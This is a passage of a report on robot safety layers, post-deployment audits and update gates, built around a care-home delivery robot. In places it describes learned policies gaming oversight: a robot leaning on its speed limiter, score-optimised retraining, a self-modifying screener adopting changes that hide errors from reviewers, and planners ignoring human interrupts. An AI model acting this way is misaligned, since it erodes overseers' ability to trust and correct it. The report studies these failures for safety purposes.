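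With the filter on, π0.5 trained on ordinary demonstrations almost stopped completing tasks, because the filter pushed the arm into positions that the policy had not learned to handle. Broader training solved most of this problem but could not replace the filter. When Huang and colleagues switched the filter off, π0.5 trained on varied demonstrations collided in 20% of sponge runs with familiar obstacles and 50% with unfamiliar ones. When trained on avoidance demonstrations, it collided in 35% and 65% of these runs, respectively.

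An update to a robot that keeps learning can make the safety layer much more disruptive without making the robot less safe. For example, a care-home robot that can no longer resume its task after an intervention may stay stopped in front of a parked wheelchair, delaying lunch.

A safety layer can also limit the loss in task success by braking along the path the policy has already planned, which keeps the robot in situations familiar from training. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, tested this in simulation and on three tasks in which a real robot worked with people. Task success was up to 68% better than with methods such as control barrier functions. Braking suits situations where a person will soon move out of the way, but as Huang and colleagues note, it cannot take the robot around an obstacle that stays in place.

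### Training a policy to follow norms

A maker can also train the policy itself to respect encoded rules. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes Neufeld's method, in which the learner keeps separate estimates of each action's future reward and future rule violations. It narrows the choice to the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the one with the highest expected reward.

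Suppose a robot is at a bedroom door. Waiting has an expected reward of −40 and no expected violations, while going in has an expected reward of −8 and 0.9 expected violations. With an ordinary penalty of 10 per violation, going in would score −17 and waiting −40, so the robot would go in. Under Neufeld's ranking, it waits no matter how much time going in would save.

In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, the learner played Pac-Man under a rule against eating ghosts. Training with the rule cut the number of ghosts eaten to about a sixth. A separate supervisor that checked each action against the rule stopped an ordinary learner from eating any, but the learner then played far worse. Combining the two gave the best results overall, with no ghosts eaten and the highest win rates. A game is very different from a care home, but the experiment shows why a maker might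 want both a supervisor to enforce the rule and training that teaches the policy to do its job within it.

Only the supervisor counts as a fixed layer. The estimates of future violations are learned, so the next update can change them. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) proposes a "restraining bolt", in which an authority writes rules about features of the world that it observes for itself, and the learner adapts its goals to conform "as much as possible". This conformity is also learned, so the next update can change it too.

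### A wrong model of the world

The limiter starts braking at 2.36 m, a distance calculated for a robot that can slow by 0.5 m/s every second. If the home replaces its carpet with vinyl and the robot can slow by only 0.3 m/s every second, slowing down takes a full second, and the limiter should start braking at about 3.1 m. The guarantee no longer holds, even though neither the policy nor the limiter has changed.

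A policy update can have the same effect. Suppose the robot learns to save a trip by carrying two loads of linen at once. If the maker tested the brakes with only one load, the robot may now need more room to slow down than the limiter allows. "Any policy" therefore means any policy that keeps the robot within the conditions the layer was designed for. The layer should check those conditions where it can, for example by weighing the load and keeping the robot from moving if the load is too heavy.

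A mistake in the layer's software would affect every robot that uses it. *GURU* reports that in nuclear power, where operators have long used digital controls, the main worry about shared failures is a software fault present in every identical copy. A second copy of the same limiter would not protect against such a fault. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends backups that use different algorithms or sensors, which are less likely to fail together.

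### Learned perception inside the layer

Huang and colleagues' filter located the obstacle with a neural network, so its mathematical guarantee of safety holds only if the network finds the obstacle and places it correctly. The network evidently did this well enough in their scenes, but other filters that rely on perception have done worse. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that protects the whole arm and whatever it is holding, whereas Huang and colleagues' filter modelled only the end of the arm. On a simulated benchmark, the VLPSA filter raised the share of runs without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2% and also improved task success, but about one run in eleven still ended in a collision.

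*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) compares filters that receive the true state of the scene with filters that work from images and language. The true-state filters let the robot complete more tasks, with similar or fewer collisions. The image-based filters still had high collision rates on a grabbing task and a wiping task. Waldner and colleagues' planner, which blocked unlawful pushes of a cube, also did much better when it received the cube's true position.

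Even a frozen perception network depends on where the policy takes the robot, and in one design the safety filter is hardly separate from the policy. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a filter that treats every tracked object as a possible obstacle except the one the robot is trying to reach. The filter identifies that object from the policy's own attention, a set of internal weights over parts of the image, so it needs no extra model to find the target. But if an update changed those weights, the filter could exempt the wrong object, perhaps a resident's hand instead of the cup beside it. A maker who uses this design should retest the filter after every update.

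The care-home limiter avoids learned perception only if its sensor works without it. A laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest surface, but it cannot distinguish a person from a wall. A robot 0.6 m wide in the middle of a corridor 2 m wide has a wall 0.7 m away on each side, so a limiter that treated every surface as a person would hold it to 0.5 m/s along the whole corridor. The maker could subtract the walls using a map, which has to stay correct, or recognise people with a neural network, which would make the limiter depend on learned perception again. For a robot that carries lunch, accepting the lower speed may be the best choice.

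### A policy that relies on the limiter

Training can make a policy less careful when a safety layer is in place. In March, the robot slows down on its own as it approaches a resident, and the speed limiter acts on only 2% of passes. Slowing early reduces the robot's reward, and because the limiter prevents every breach, no delivery counts as a failure for speeding. By June, the policy might have learned to drive at full speed and leave the braking to the limiter, which now acts on 60% of passes.

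If the limiter never fails, residents are as safe as before, at least from speeding. But suppose it fails once in every 10,000 times it has to act. With 200 passes a day, it would have to act 1,460 times a year at March's rate, so we would expect about one breach in seven years. By June the policy is less careful. At that month's rate the limiter would have to act 43,800 times a year, so we would expect more than four breaches a year even though the limiter is just as reliable.

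This example follows from how the reward works and is not an experimental result. The maker could prevent the problem by penalizing the policy for each intervention during training. An auditor can look for it by comparing how often the limiter acted before and after each update.

### Harms that no single action causes

Suppose the shortcut through the day room takes the robot past Mrs Hall's armchair 36 times a day, up from 4 in March. Each pass is below 0.5 m/s, so the limiter does not act, but she can no longer doze after lunch. A shield could count the passes and block the eleventh each day, but its designers would have to think of the harm first, and they wrote the shield when the robot still kept to the corridor.

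Dignity is even harder to protect with a fixed layer, because a limiter needs something it can measure, and no sensor can detect that a resident feels exposed. A fixed layer could enforce a ban on early linen rounds, or the tags on door handles, through every policy update, but those measures would still have gaps. The separation argument therefore works for the speed rule, but the dignity requirement still depends on people watching what the robot does.

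### When stopping is unsafe

Simplex needs a simple controller that can always make the robot safe, and for a delivery robot the obvious choice is one that stops. During a fire, a robot that stops in the middle of the 2 m corridor leaves 0.7 m on each side, which is too narrow for many wheelchairs. Pulling over to the wall first leaves 1.4 m, but the simple controller then has to steer as well as brake, so there is more to verify.

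The extra work would also keep the robot from forgetting how to respond to the fire alarm. If the simple controller handles the alarm, practice at delivering lunch can't erase the response.

Other tasks may have no safe way to stop. A robot helping someone out of a chair can hurt them by freezing halfway, letting go or carrying on. The maker would have to build a controller that can lower the person from any point in the movement, and verify that it works for people of different weights who may not keep still. Without such a controller, the decision module has no safe region to keep the robot in.

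### How common separate safety layers are

In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) assessed 324 models against 149 criteria for industrial use. Robotic foundation models are large models that engineers can adapt to many tasks and robots with little extra work. Three of the safety criteria are directly relevant to the separation argument.

| Criterion | Models that met it, out of 324 |
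|---|---|
| Safety checks run separately from the actions and can block them in real time | 1 |
| Several independent safety mechanisms | 5 |
| Safety rules stay in force, and someone verifies safety again, after retraining or other adaptation | 0 |

A language model made these judgements from the published papers, with instructions to reject anything that a paper did not clearly support. The researchers compared its answers with an expert's on three papers. It missed 22.6% of the criteria that the expert considered met and wrongly accepted 1.9% of those the expert considered unmet. At a 1.9% error rate, about six of the 324 models would pass any given criterion by mistake, so even the counts of one and five may be too high. The comparison is also weak evidence of the language model's accuracy on safety criteria, because the expert found only one safety criterion met in all three papers.

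The survey covers papers about models, mostly from research, rather than finished products. A robot maker may buy a model and build its own safety layer around it, which the model's developers would have no reason to describe. Still, the zero in the last row means that buyers cannot expect a model's paper to show that its safety functions still work after retraining. They need that evidence from the company that built the robot.

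## What have audits of learning robots examined and found?

The company that builds a robot benefits from a favourable safety report, so a buyer may want an independent check. Researchers have been developing ways to do such checks since at least 2021, but they have mostly published frameworks and simulated trials, and little about robots in use.

### Ticks and crosses

In 2021, Bharadhwaj urged robot-learning researchers to develop rigorous audits for their robots. He offered high-level guidance and said he was not attempting a concrete framework.

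Before the robot enters service, a group of auditors watches it attempt each task. They divide the run into stretches of time and give each stretch a tick if the robot behaved both safely and as people would want, or a cross if it failed on either count. The share of ticks goes on a specification sheet, along with a measure of how much the auditors disagreed. In an illustrative example, one task scores 0.87 ± 0.11 and another 0.52 ± 0.08. The buyer receives the sheet with the robot and uses it to decide which tasks to give it.

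A score based on the share of intervals in which a robot behaves well can hide a serious failure. Suppose auditors mark the care-home robot every ten seconds during a 200-second delivery. If it runs over a resident's foot in one interval and behaves well in the other 19, it scores 0.95. Like any test report, the score sheet would also be out of date after the May update.

Bharadhwaj wanted auditors to take part in training too. After a cross, they would replace the robot's reward function with another from a prepared set, and training would continue. He admitted that this was impractical as described, because people cannot watch a robot for days, a changing reward makes learning harder, and somebody has to write a sensible set of rewards first. He reported no experiment. Research on auditing has grown since then, and *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits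 that examine how the parts of AI systems work together, lists his paper among its documents.

### Cleaning robots in hospital ventilation

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and robust, and to perform consistently. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) points out that such provisions set expectations without specifying how to audit them. Someone still has to decide how many trips to observe, under what conditions, and how much variation counts as consistent.

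In *Auditing a Robotic System for the AI Act*, Lucaj, Bok and van der Smagt (2026) studied a real case of robots that clean ventilation systems in EU hospitals and use reinforcement learning for control. Their framework turns AI Act duties, such as risk management, human oversight and monitoring after sale, into audit criteria and working practices for each stage of the robot's life. It also accounts for the Machinery Regulation and requirements specific to the setting.

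They found that auditing helped with compliance and improved the system when it started early. They also found existing audit methods inadequate for such robots, because most were designed for software and for models trained on labelled examples. Much of the evidence for a robot may come from simulation, and Lucaj and colleagues conclude that such evidence of compliance does not guarantee safety in the real world. Responsibility is also spread over several parties, which in a hospital might include the maker, a cleaning contractor and the technicians who look after the ducts.

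The conclusion about simulation comes from a real deployment and is consistent with the errors researchers have found in simulated benchmarks. An auditor could still use simulated runs to check which way a cleaning robot turns at a junction, but should ask for physical trials of anything that depends on grip, dust or worn brushes.

The robots learned their policy through reinforcement learning, and a maker can freeze such a policy before delivery. The paper's abstract does not specify whether the robots kept learning in the hospitals, so the study is not evidence that anyone has audited a robot whose policy changed after deployment.

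The criteria should remain useful under the Machinery Regulation's coming AI requirements, because those must reflect the same duties. Makers of other products can use *Assessing High-Risk Systems* (2025), which similarly links the Act's obligations to technical and organisational checks and applies them to an AI system for the car industry.

### Auditing the company's documents

An auditor can also examine the company instead of the robot. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) presents a method based on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. The researchers demonstrated the method on documents they wrote for an invented company, Meridian Robotics, which builds and operates mobile robots. The documents covered risk management, changes to the product, staff competence, monitoring and corrective action. The method produced findings, a maturity level, a target and a recommended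 action from them.

The researchers also applied the method in hindsight to a 2023 incident involving a Cruise robotaxi. They present both exercises as demonstrations and do not claim to have validated the method. Even a validated version could miss unsafe behavior, because a company with an excellent procedure for approving updates could still release one that makes the care-home robot pass armchairs too fast. Auditors would need records of what the robot did to detect this.

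### Scoring runs before and after retraining

*SAFE-SMART* (Sanano, An and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of auditing and retraining a policy between regulators and designers. The regulators, who don't need to look inside the policy, write safety rules in signal temporal logic, collect 100 recorded runs and score each run against each rule. The designers use the scores to change the reward and retrain the policy, and the regulators then score the new version.

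Two numbers summarise the 100 scores for a rule:

TRV = Σ ρᵢ and LRV = min ρᵢ

where ρᵢ is the score of run i, negative if the run broke the rule. The Total Robustness Value (TRV) measures overall performance. The Largest Robustness Value (LRV) is, despite its name, the lowest score, so it identifies the worst breach.

Sanano and colleagues tried this on a driver in the video game *Mario Kart* and on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that had to reach random goals while avoiding obstacles. In the game, the first scores showed that the driver often sped and left the track. Because the regulators put safety ahead of lap times, the designers added a penalty for speeding, increased the penalty for leaving the track and reduced the penalty for slow laps. For the robot, the designers penalised abrupt changes in turning and increased the penalty for being close to obstacles.

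| Rule | Runs that kept it, out of 100 | TRV | LRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game: obey the speed limit | 30 → 83 | −13 → 1,008 | −12 → −10 |
| Game: return to the track promptly | 8 → 99 | −1,740 → 80 | −19 → −19 |
| Game: finish the lap in time | 86 → 100 | 86 → 100 | 0 → 1 |
| Robot: no long, sharp turns | 9 → 36 | −1.43 → −0.45 | −0.03 → −0.03 |
| Robot: reach the goal in time | 18 → 54 | −39.6 → −13.87 | −1.65 → −0.88 |
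| Robot: do not linger near obstacles | 45 → 67 | 2.05 → 10.09 | −0.23 → −0.23 |

More runs kept every rule after retraining, but on three of the six rules the worst breach was as bad as before. Sanano and colleagues correctly report a 300% improvement on sharp turns, but 64 of the 100 runs still broke that rule. An auditor should not rely on the total. Before retraining, 55 runs broke the obstacle rule, but the TRV was still positive because wide margins in some runs outweighed breaches in others.

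It is unclear how much of the robot's improvement came from the audit. Sanano and colleagues started with a policy that had practised for only 500 episodes, as an example of a poorly trained and unsafe robot. They then trained it for a few hundred more episodes with the new reward. Extra practice with the old reward might also have helped, but they did not report training a second copy that way for comparison.

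They also ran both versions on a physical TurtleBot3 in a 2.5 m by 2.5 m enclosure, at half speed. The original often failed to reach its goal, while the retrained version succeeded, although it turned more often than in simulation. They give no scores for these runs.

Sanano and colleagues warn that the method may not suit rules about events that rarely or never occur in the recorded runs. The care-home robot's response to a fire alarm is one example. The rule "if the alarm sounds, pull over and stop" counts as kept in every run where the alarm doesn't sound. A robot that had forgotten the response could therefore keep the rule in all 100 of 100 runs. To test the response, the regulators would have to set off the alarm in some of the runs.

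Using the same rules to guide retraining and to judge the result is also risky, because designers may improve the scores without making the robot safer in other respects. A regulator could keep a few rules and routes secret for the final check. Each cycle takes considerable time and computing power, so the method would suit gated updates better than a robot that learns every night.

### Upgrades and recovery in simulated homes

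Sanano and colleagues compared a policy before and after a change, whereas *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested changes made during a task. The researchers simulated household robots whose software plans tasks from a set of capabilities, such as picking up an object or opening a cabinet. In 25 trials, they released a new version of a capability, changed its permissions or withdrew it. A good system would detect the change, check its plan against the new permissions, and then continue or refuse.

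Qin and colleagues tested four planners. One planned only for task completion, one chose the actions it rated most feasible, and one wrote its own code to combine capabilities. The fourth, which they call "governed", had added components that checked permissions and versions and kept a log.

| Planner | Upgrades noticed | Rate of permission violations | Adaptation score (0 to 1) | Tasks completed |
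|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-only | 40% | 50% | 0 | 100% |
| Feasibility-based | 68% | 28% | 0 | 100% |
| Code-writing | 40% | 47% | 0 | 100% |
| Governed | 100% | 0% | 0.32 | 80% |

The governed planner completed the fewest tasks, so an auditor who looked only at task completion would have ranked it last. About a fifth of the trials had no fully correct answer, for instance because two policies gave contradictory permissions. In these trials, the governed planner took the cautious option.

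The governed planner's perfect detection is unsurprising, since the researchers had given it a version checker. Its adaptation score of 0.32 is more informative, because it suggests that noticing an upgrade is much easier than working out whether the old plan is still valid. The 25 trials without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to 11%, by the same calculation as for clean test runs.

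The recovery tests were less informative. Qin and colleagues made grasps fail, blocked paths and let capabilities time out, sometimes following one fault with a second. All four planners got full marks for containing failures and for asking for help only when appropriate, yet they completed only 44% to 48% of the tasks. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the tests did not challenge recovery enough, because a planner could retry blindly without breaking a rule. In a care home, a robot that retried blindly could push again at a door with someone behind it.

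Another set of trials tested whether a person could interrupt the robot. The governed planner detected and complied with every request. The code-writing planner detected 56% and complied with 40%, and the other two detected none. All four still scored a perfect 1.0 on a measure called "override integrity", so an auditor should read the separate results before trusting any combined score.

The researchers wrote the permissions and the correct answers themselves, and they accept that nobody has shown that a high score predicts fewer incidents in service. They also report the code-writing planner's rate of detecting faults such as degraded sensors inconsistently, giving 40% in one passage and 88% in another.

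The bigger limitation for a robot that learns on site is that every upgrade in these tests came with a signal that a version checker could read, whereas the care-home robot began taking its shortcut through the day room without any such signal.

None of these studies followed one robot through successive updates in service, and it is uncertain whether anyone has published an audit that did.

### The records an auditor would need

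Suppose that on 12 June the care-home robot runs over a resident's foot in the day room, and the home hires an auditor. Five kinds of record would each answer a different question:

- The sensor log gives the robot's speed, 0.55 m/s, and the distance it measured to the resident, 1.05 m.
- The record of interventions shows that the speed limiter did not act and that a carer pressed the stop button. It also shows that carers stopped the robot 11 times in the previous week, compared with 3 times a week in March.
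- The stored policy versions allow a comparison. Given the same sensor readings, every version up to 1 June slows down, and the version of 2 June does not.
- The training data for that update include 30 deliveries in which a carer, late with lunch, drove the robot quickly past the armchairs.
- The maker's reason for the change was to reduce late lunches, and its engineers tested the new version only in corridors.

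An auditor with only the sensor log could report that the robot was moving too fast with a person so close, and would probably blame the distance sensor. The other records show that the robot had also become less careful and the maker had trained it on bad examples.

The versions are small enough to keep. A policy with 3 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 6 GB. Saving a complete copy every night for a year takes about 2.2 TB, which fits on one ordinary hard disk.

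Replay has limits on a real robot. Zhou and colleagues could regenerate each simulated episode exactly because they had stored its random seed and the motor commands at every step. Nobody can exactly regenerate events in a day room full of people. The auditor can find the first moment at which the March policy would have acted differently, but the recording does not show how the resident would have responded to a slower robot.

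### Update opacity

Update opacity means that the people who use or check a system cannot tell how or why an update changed its behaviour. This differs from the opacity of a neural network. The carers never understood how the March policy worked, but after a few weeks they knew that the robot would wait at the dining-room door and let them pass. If an update changes that behaviour and nobody tells them, they will wrongly expect the robot to wait, and someone carrying hot soup may walk into it.

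Replaying recorded sensor data through the robot's earlier and later versions often shows how its behaviour changed. If the two versions act differently in 300 of 10,000 recorded moments, and 240 of those are beside armchairs, the auditor knows to watch the robot there. Carers would also know where to watch if they were given a short note in plain language, such as "Since Tuesday the robot no longer waits at the dining-room door."

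Finding out why a robot's behaviour changed is harder, because the auditor needs the training data and the reward. If the change came in a release from the maker, the auditor can ask the engineer who chose them. If the robot learned it on site overnight, there may be no human decision to explain, and the accurate reason to record would be that the new behaviour earned more reward. In that case, the robot should record which deliveries led to the change and how each was scored, so that someone can later judge whether the reward was sensible.

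### The ethical black box

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot should carry an "ethical black box". Like an aircraft's flight data recorder, it would continuously record sensor readings and relevant information about the robot's internal state. Investigators could use these records after an accident to establish what happened and who was responsible.

*The Responsible Robotics & AI consortium project will come to an end*, an article from the Munich robotics institute MIRMI, describes related work in care. Researchers there record people interacting with a robot so that they can later account for the AI's decisions. They display the recording in a virtual environment that shows all the forces involved, and have developed an example for a service robot called Garmi. They consider such records especially important for elderly, ill and disabled people. A record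 of the force would help a resident who cannot describe how a robot gripped her arm.

A learning robot needs more than a flight recorder. Investigators can look up an aircraft's design after an accident, but the policy that caused a robot's accident may no longer exist the next day. The recorder would therefore have to log exactly which policy, adapters and memories were in use at each moment, and the maker would have to keep copies of them. Investigators also open a flight recorder because something has visibly gone wrong. The seven o'clock linen round caused no accident, so they might never have opened its recordings.

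### Privacy, trade secrets and control of the logs

Sensor logs detailed enough for an audit can intrude on residents' privacy. Under its value record, the care-home robot must not store images of bedrooms, but an auditor may need images to check whether it recognised people correctly. If the robot stores only its own distance estimates, the auditor cannot check them.

A reasonable compromise would be to log speeds, distances and interventions continuously, but save images only in shared rooms, from the few seconds around each intervention, and delete them after a fixed period. The auditor could check bedroom deliveries by staging them with staff in place of residents. This would miss some errors, but finding them would not justify keeping permanent video of people being washed.

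Training data raise the same problem on a larger scale. With fleet learning, an auditor who asks what changed the robot in one home may receive recordings of residents in twenty others, who never agreed to let an auditor see them. The maker could first provide counts of deliveries by site, situation and outcome, and let the auditor view individual recordings at the maker's premises only where the counts look odd.

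Makers also have a legitimate reason to keep a policy's parameters secret, since a competitor could use them to copy it. Methods such as that of Sanano and colleagues don't require the parameters because they need only recorded runs. Qin and colleagues suggest adding an external permission checker and logger to a policy that nobody can inspect. These approaches can establish what a robot did, but not which data made it do so.

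An auditor can compare versions without taking a copy of the parameters. The maker can run the March and June policies on its own computers, using sensor data from the auditor, and return the resulting actions. The auditor then needs proof that the maker ran the right files. On each release date, the maker could deposit a cryptographic hash of the policy file with a third party. The hash is a short code calculated from the file. It reveals nothing useful about the contents and would no longer match if anyone altered the file.

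The maker's control of the logs is a harder problem than secrecy. The maker usually decides what the robot records, where the records go and how long to keep them, and the Machinery Regulation gives the home's auditor no right to see them. A maker facing a claim for damages has a reason to keep few records or release only favourable ones.

The home can reduce this dependence through its purchase contract. The contract could specify the records, give the auditor a right to see them, and require the robot to send a copy to storage that the maker cannot edit. The auditor should also check that the log is complete. If the kitchen's tray list shows 40 deliveries on 12 June and the robot's log shows 37, the auditor should ask about the missing three before scoring the rest.

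## Can compliance be measured continuously after deployment?

An audit can explain why the care-home robot ran over a resident's foot on 12 June, but learning on 3 June that the robot no longer slowed down beside armchairs would have helped more. Researchers have proposed three ways to keep a judgement of compliance up to date. A dynamic safety case ties the argument for a robot's safety to data from the field. Dynamic certification expands or withdraws the robot's permissions as evidence comes in. An update gate tests each new policy before the robot may use it.

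### Dynamic safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), Denney, Pai and Habli coined the term "dynamic safety case" for a safety case that engineers keep valid throughout a system's life.

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) gives the example of an aircraft that taxis by itself, using a neural network to estimate its position. The accident to prevent is running off the side of the runway. The aircraft first strays too far from the centreline, and barriers such as a runtime monitor and emergency braking should then keep it on the runway. Each event and barrier gets an indicator, which consists of something to count, a threshold, and the amount of operation over which to count.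 One indicator allows at most one runway excursion in a million taxi operations.

For the care-home robot, the accident is hitting someone, the event before it is passing them too fast, and the barriers are the policy's own slowing and the speed limiter. One indicator might be that the limiter acts on no more than 2% of passes. If an update raises that share to 60%, the safety case no longer has evidence that the policy slows down by itself, and the engineers know before anyone is hurt which part of the argument to repair.

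Denney and Pai want to catch "practical drift", in which a series of trade-offs that seem reasonable uses up the safety margin while no accidents are recorded. In their example, an airport lets the aircraft stray further from the centreline in good weather so that it clears the runway sooner. The care-home robot's faster rounds could use up its margin in the same way.

A dynamic safety case doesn't stop a bad update, since the indicators change only once the robot is using the new policy. It is also a lot of work to maintain. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists three difficulties: too much operational data, revising an argument automatically when behaviour changes, and a lack of common standards. Someone would have to check the argument daily for a robot that learns every night.

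### Dynamic certification

In dynamic certification, the certifier approves a narrow use and widens the approval as evidence accumulates, much as regulators do with new drugs. Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth*, suggest that a drone might start in rural areas by day and later earn permission to fly at night or over towns. For a city delivery robot, they propose simulation, then trials in a controlled area with situations chosen to make it fail, and finally closely monitored service. The certifier can restrict or revoke permission if performance gets worse.

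The care-home robot might be allowed only in the corridors at first and in the day room later. If the June update made it pass armchairs too fast, the certifier could withdraw permission for the day room but not the corridors. But the robot qualified for the day room with its March policy, and Bakirtzis and colleagues don't specify how much the evidence from that policy should count after an update. They also list basic tools that certifiers still lack, such as good models of how pedestrians behave. They warn that without progress on these tools, dynamic certification could become a checklist that repeats the failures of "deploy and monitor".

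### Update gates

A gate acts earliest of the three, because the robot keeps its old policy until the new one passes. In *When Validation Stops Learning*, Ma and Wu (2026) describe a gate that compares the new policy with stored earlier ones in fresh paired trials. It accepts an update if the results show at least a preset improvement on the current task and no more than a preset loss on any old one. It rejects the update if the results show that either condition is not met, and defers the decision if they are inconclusive.

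The number of trials depends on the statistical method. Ma and Wu consider three comparisons, a tolerated loss of 5 percentage points, and a 5% chance of ever accepting an update that breaks the conditions. If the two policies never differ in outcome, a common general-purpose method still needs 4,229 pairs of runs per comparison to show that an old skill has survived, while a method that counts how often the outcomes differ needs 117. At two runs per pair, the second method takes 702 runs for all three comparisons, or 18 days of the care-home robot's deliveries.

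However, a 5-point loss would be far too much for the speed limit. With a tolerance of 0.1 points, the better method needs about 6,000 pairs per comparison. The robot would take about two and a half years to complete the runs, so the maker would have to use simulation, a fleet, or a structural argument, such as one based on a fixed speed limiter.

Ma and Wu tested the gate in a very simple simulation in which a robot learned ten pushing tasks in turn. The gate could use up to 2,000 trials per update.

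| How the robot handled updates | Updates adopted | Final success | Forgetting (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept its first policy | 0% | 31.4% | 0 |
| Adopted all, by direct fine-tuning | 100% | 28.1% | 79.9 |
| Adopted all, while also practising on old data | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Used the gate with the better method | 37.1% | 59.6% | 0 |

The gate prevented forgetting, but it missed about 60% of opportunities for useful updates. Practising on old data worked better without any gate. A maker should therefore improve the training first and use the gate as a check on it, especially since a real robot will forget in less predictable ways than the simulated one did.

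A gate matters more when people notice some failures and miss others. In *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, Akhtyamov (2026) simulated software that screens cases for a lender. Reviewers saw every false alarm but checked only 5% of the cases the software had cleared. When the software adopted any change that reduced the visible errors, 309 of the 550 changes it adopted made it worse on held-out cases. With a gate that tested changes on fully labelled past cases, it adopted 144 of 7,449 proposals, and none was found to be harmful. This is weak evidence that the gate works, because the audit cases were very similar to the gate's own. The care home has a similar imbalance, since everyone notices when lunch is late but few people notice when the robot passes someone too fast.

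Akhtyamov's gate could also block good changes. In the hardest setting, it rejected the correct repair in half of the runs with its fixed tolerance, but accepted the repair in all ten when the tolerance was doubled. When the past cases were still judged by an old rule, the gate rejected all 8,490 proposals. If the care home lowered its speed limit, the maker would first have to rescore its old recordings under the new limit.

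There is less evidence from physical robots. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) reports tests on three tasks, with ten trials to judge each new policy. On one task, the system adopted an update, and the robot succeeded in 70% of 20 later tests, compared with 35% for a frozen policy. On another, the system went back to the old policy and did no worse than the frozen robot. On the third, the system chose not to train. When the researchers forced an update on that task and skipped the check, the success rate was 20%, half that of the unchanged policy.

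Ten trials can reveal a large change in success but can easily miss a rare danger. A policy that speeds past someone in 5% of runs has a 60% chance of completing ten trials without doing so. Gao and colleagues add that release tests should run the updated policy together with its monitor, safety filter and fallback, because an update can disrupt how they work together. People can also keep the final decision. *RoboLineage* (2026) describes a system in which software compares each new policy with its parent and recommends deploying it, holding it, rolling back or collecting more data. An operator has to confirm any deployment or rollback.

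### ARC's 400 hours

Eide and Holt combine parts of these ideas in two unreviewed company preprints, *ARC* (September 2026) and its sequel *ARC-2*. In *ARC*, a robot starts with provisional permission and earns full status through supervised work. If it later fails the conditions, its permitted autonomy automatically drops by one level. A near miss suspends the permission, and any harm to a vulnerable person revokes it.

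*ARC* limits autonomy by learning mode, allowing frozen robots more than robots that learn on site or from a fleet. *Position* (2026), which favours continual learning after deployment, disputes that frozen policies are safer. It argues that the world changes around them, so they either become unsafe or need people to step in. That is a fair objection to trusting a frozen robot indefinitely. But an auditor can test a frozen policy and know that the same policy will be running next week, which is a good reason to allow it more autonomy at first.

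For a robot that carries meals in a care home, Eide and Holt propose these conditions for moving from supervised work to conditional autonomy:

- at least 400 supervised hours at the site
- at most 0.25 interventions per 100 hours because of the robot's behaviour
- correct use of its fallback steps, such as withdrawing and calling for help, at least 98% of the time
- no unresolved near miss or injury

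At that rate, the robot may need one intervention in 400 hours. If interventions occur independently and at a steady rate, 400 hours without one would show with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below 0.75 per 100 hours, by the same calculation as for clean test runs. With one intervention, the upper limit rises to about 1.2 per 100 hours. To show a rate below 0.25 per 100 hours, the robot would need about 1,200 hours without an intervention, or 1,900 with one.

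The threshold therefore lets through many robots that don't meet it. A robot that needs 0.75 interventions per 100 hours, three times the limit, would pass about one time in five, and one exactly at the limit would fail about one time in four. At eight hours a day, 1,200 hours of use takes 150 days, and a robot that learned every night would have used 150 policies in that time. The number of interventions also depends on the carers, who may stop intervening once they are used to a robot that drives too fast.

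Eide and Holt say they have not validated these values empirically, and they hope a Nordic research programme on robots in residential care could supply data. Until those data exist, 400 hours is a reasonable minimum period for watching a new robot, but passing that period doesn't show that the robot meets the rate specified in the rule.

### Distance from the approved behaviour

*ARC-2* treats compliance as a distance from the approved baseline. Eide and Holt define it as

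Δ(t) = inf ‖S(t) − b‖, over all b in B

where S(t) is the robot's state at time t and B is the region of states that the approval covers. The distance is zero while the robot stays inside the region, and otherwise it is the gap to the nearest approved state. Nobody can measure a robot's whole state, so in practice an auditor would track a set of substitutes such as speeds and error rates. Eide and Holt divide these into four kinds.

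| Deviation | What has changed | Care-home example (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The policy's safety-related behaviour | Given the same sensor data, the policy of 2 June no longer slows down |
| Cognitive | Scores for abilities such as awareness of surroundings | The robot less often notices someone on the floor |
| Operational | Performance and handling of unusual cases in service | More deliveries end with a call for help |
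| Environmental | The surroundings, compared with those in the tests | A third of the residents now use wheelchairs |

A large deviation of the first three kinds leads to tighter limits, re-evaluation, suspension or revocation. If the robot's surroundings have changed, Eide and Holt instead require a new assessment or revised operating conditions, because the old baseline no longer fits those surroundings. A robot that learns on site has different files every night, so they would compare its model with a range of changes approved in advance.

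Separating changes in the robot from changes in its surroundings is sensible, but the robot's own choices can make the two hard to tell apart. When the care-home robot starts cutting through the day room, its sensors record more seated people than they did in the tests. A monitor that uses only sensor data could classify this as a change in the home, and the robot would keep its full autonomy until a new assessment. The auditor should check whether people are sitting in different places or the robot has changed its route. Even when the home has changed, it would be safer to restrict the robot until someone has reassessed it.

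Under *ARC-2*, a robot's limits tighten automatically, but people have to approve any widening. Approval is required even if the robot scores better than before, because it might have moved to easier tasks or got worse at something that nobody measures. This asymmetry is one of the best ideas in the proposal, since restricting a safe robot usually causes only minor delays, such as late lunches. The framework is untested, so nobody knows how often its alarms would be right.

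### How long it takes to notice a change

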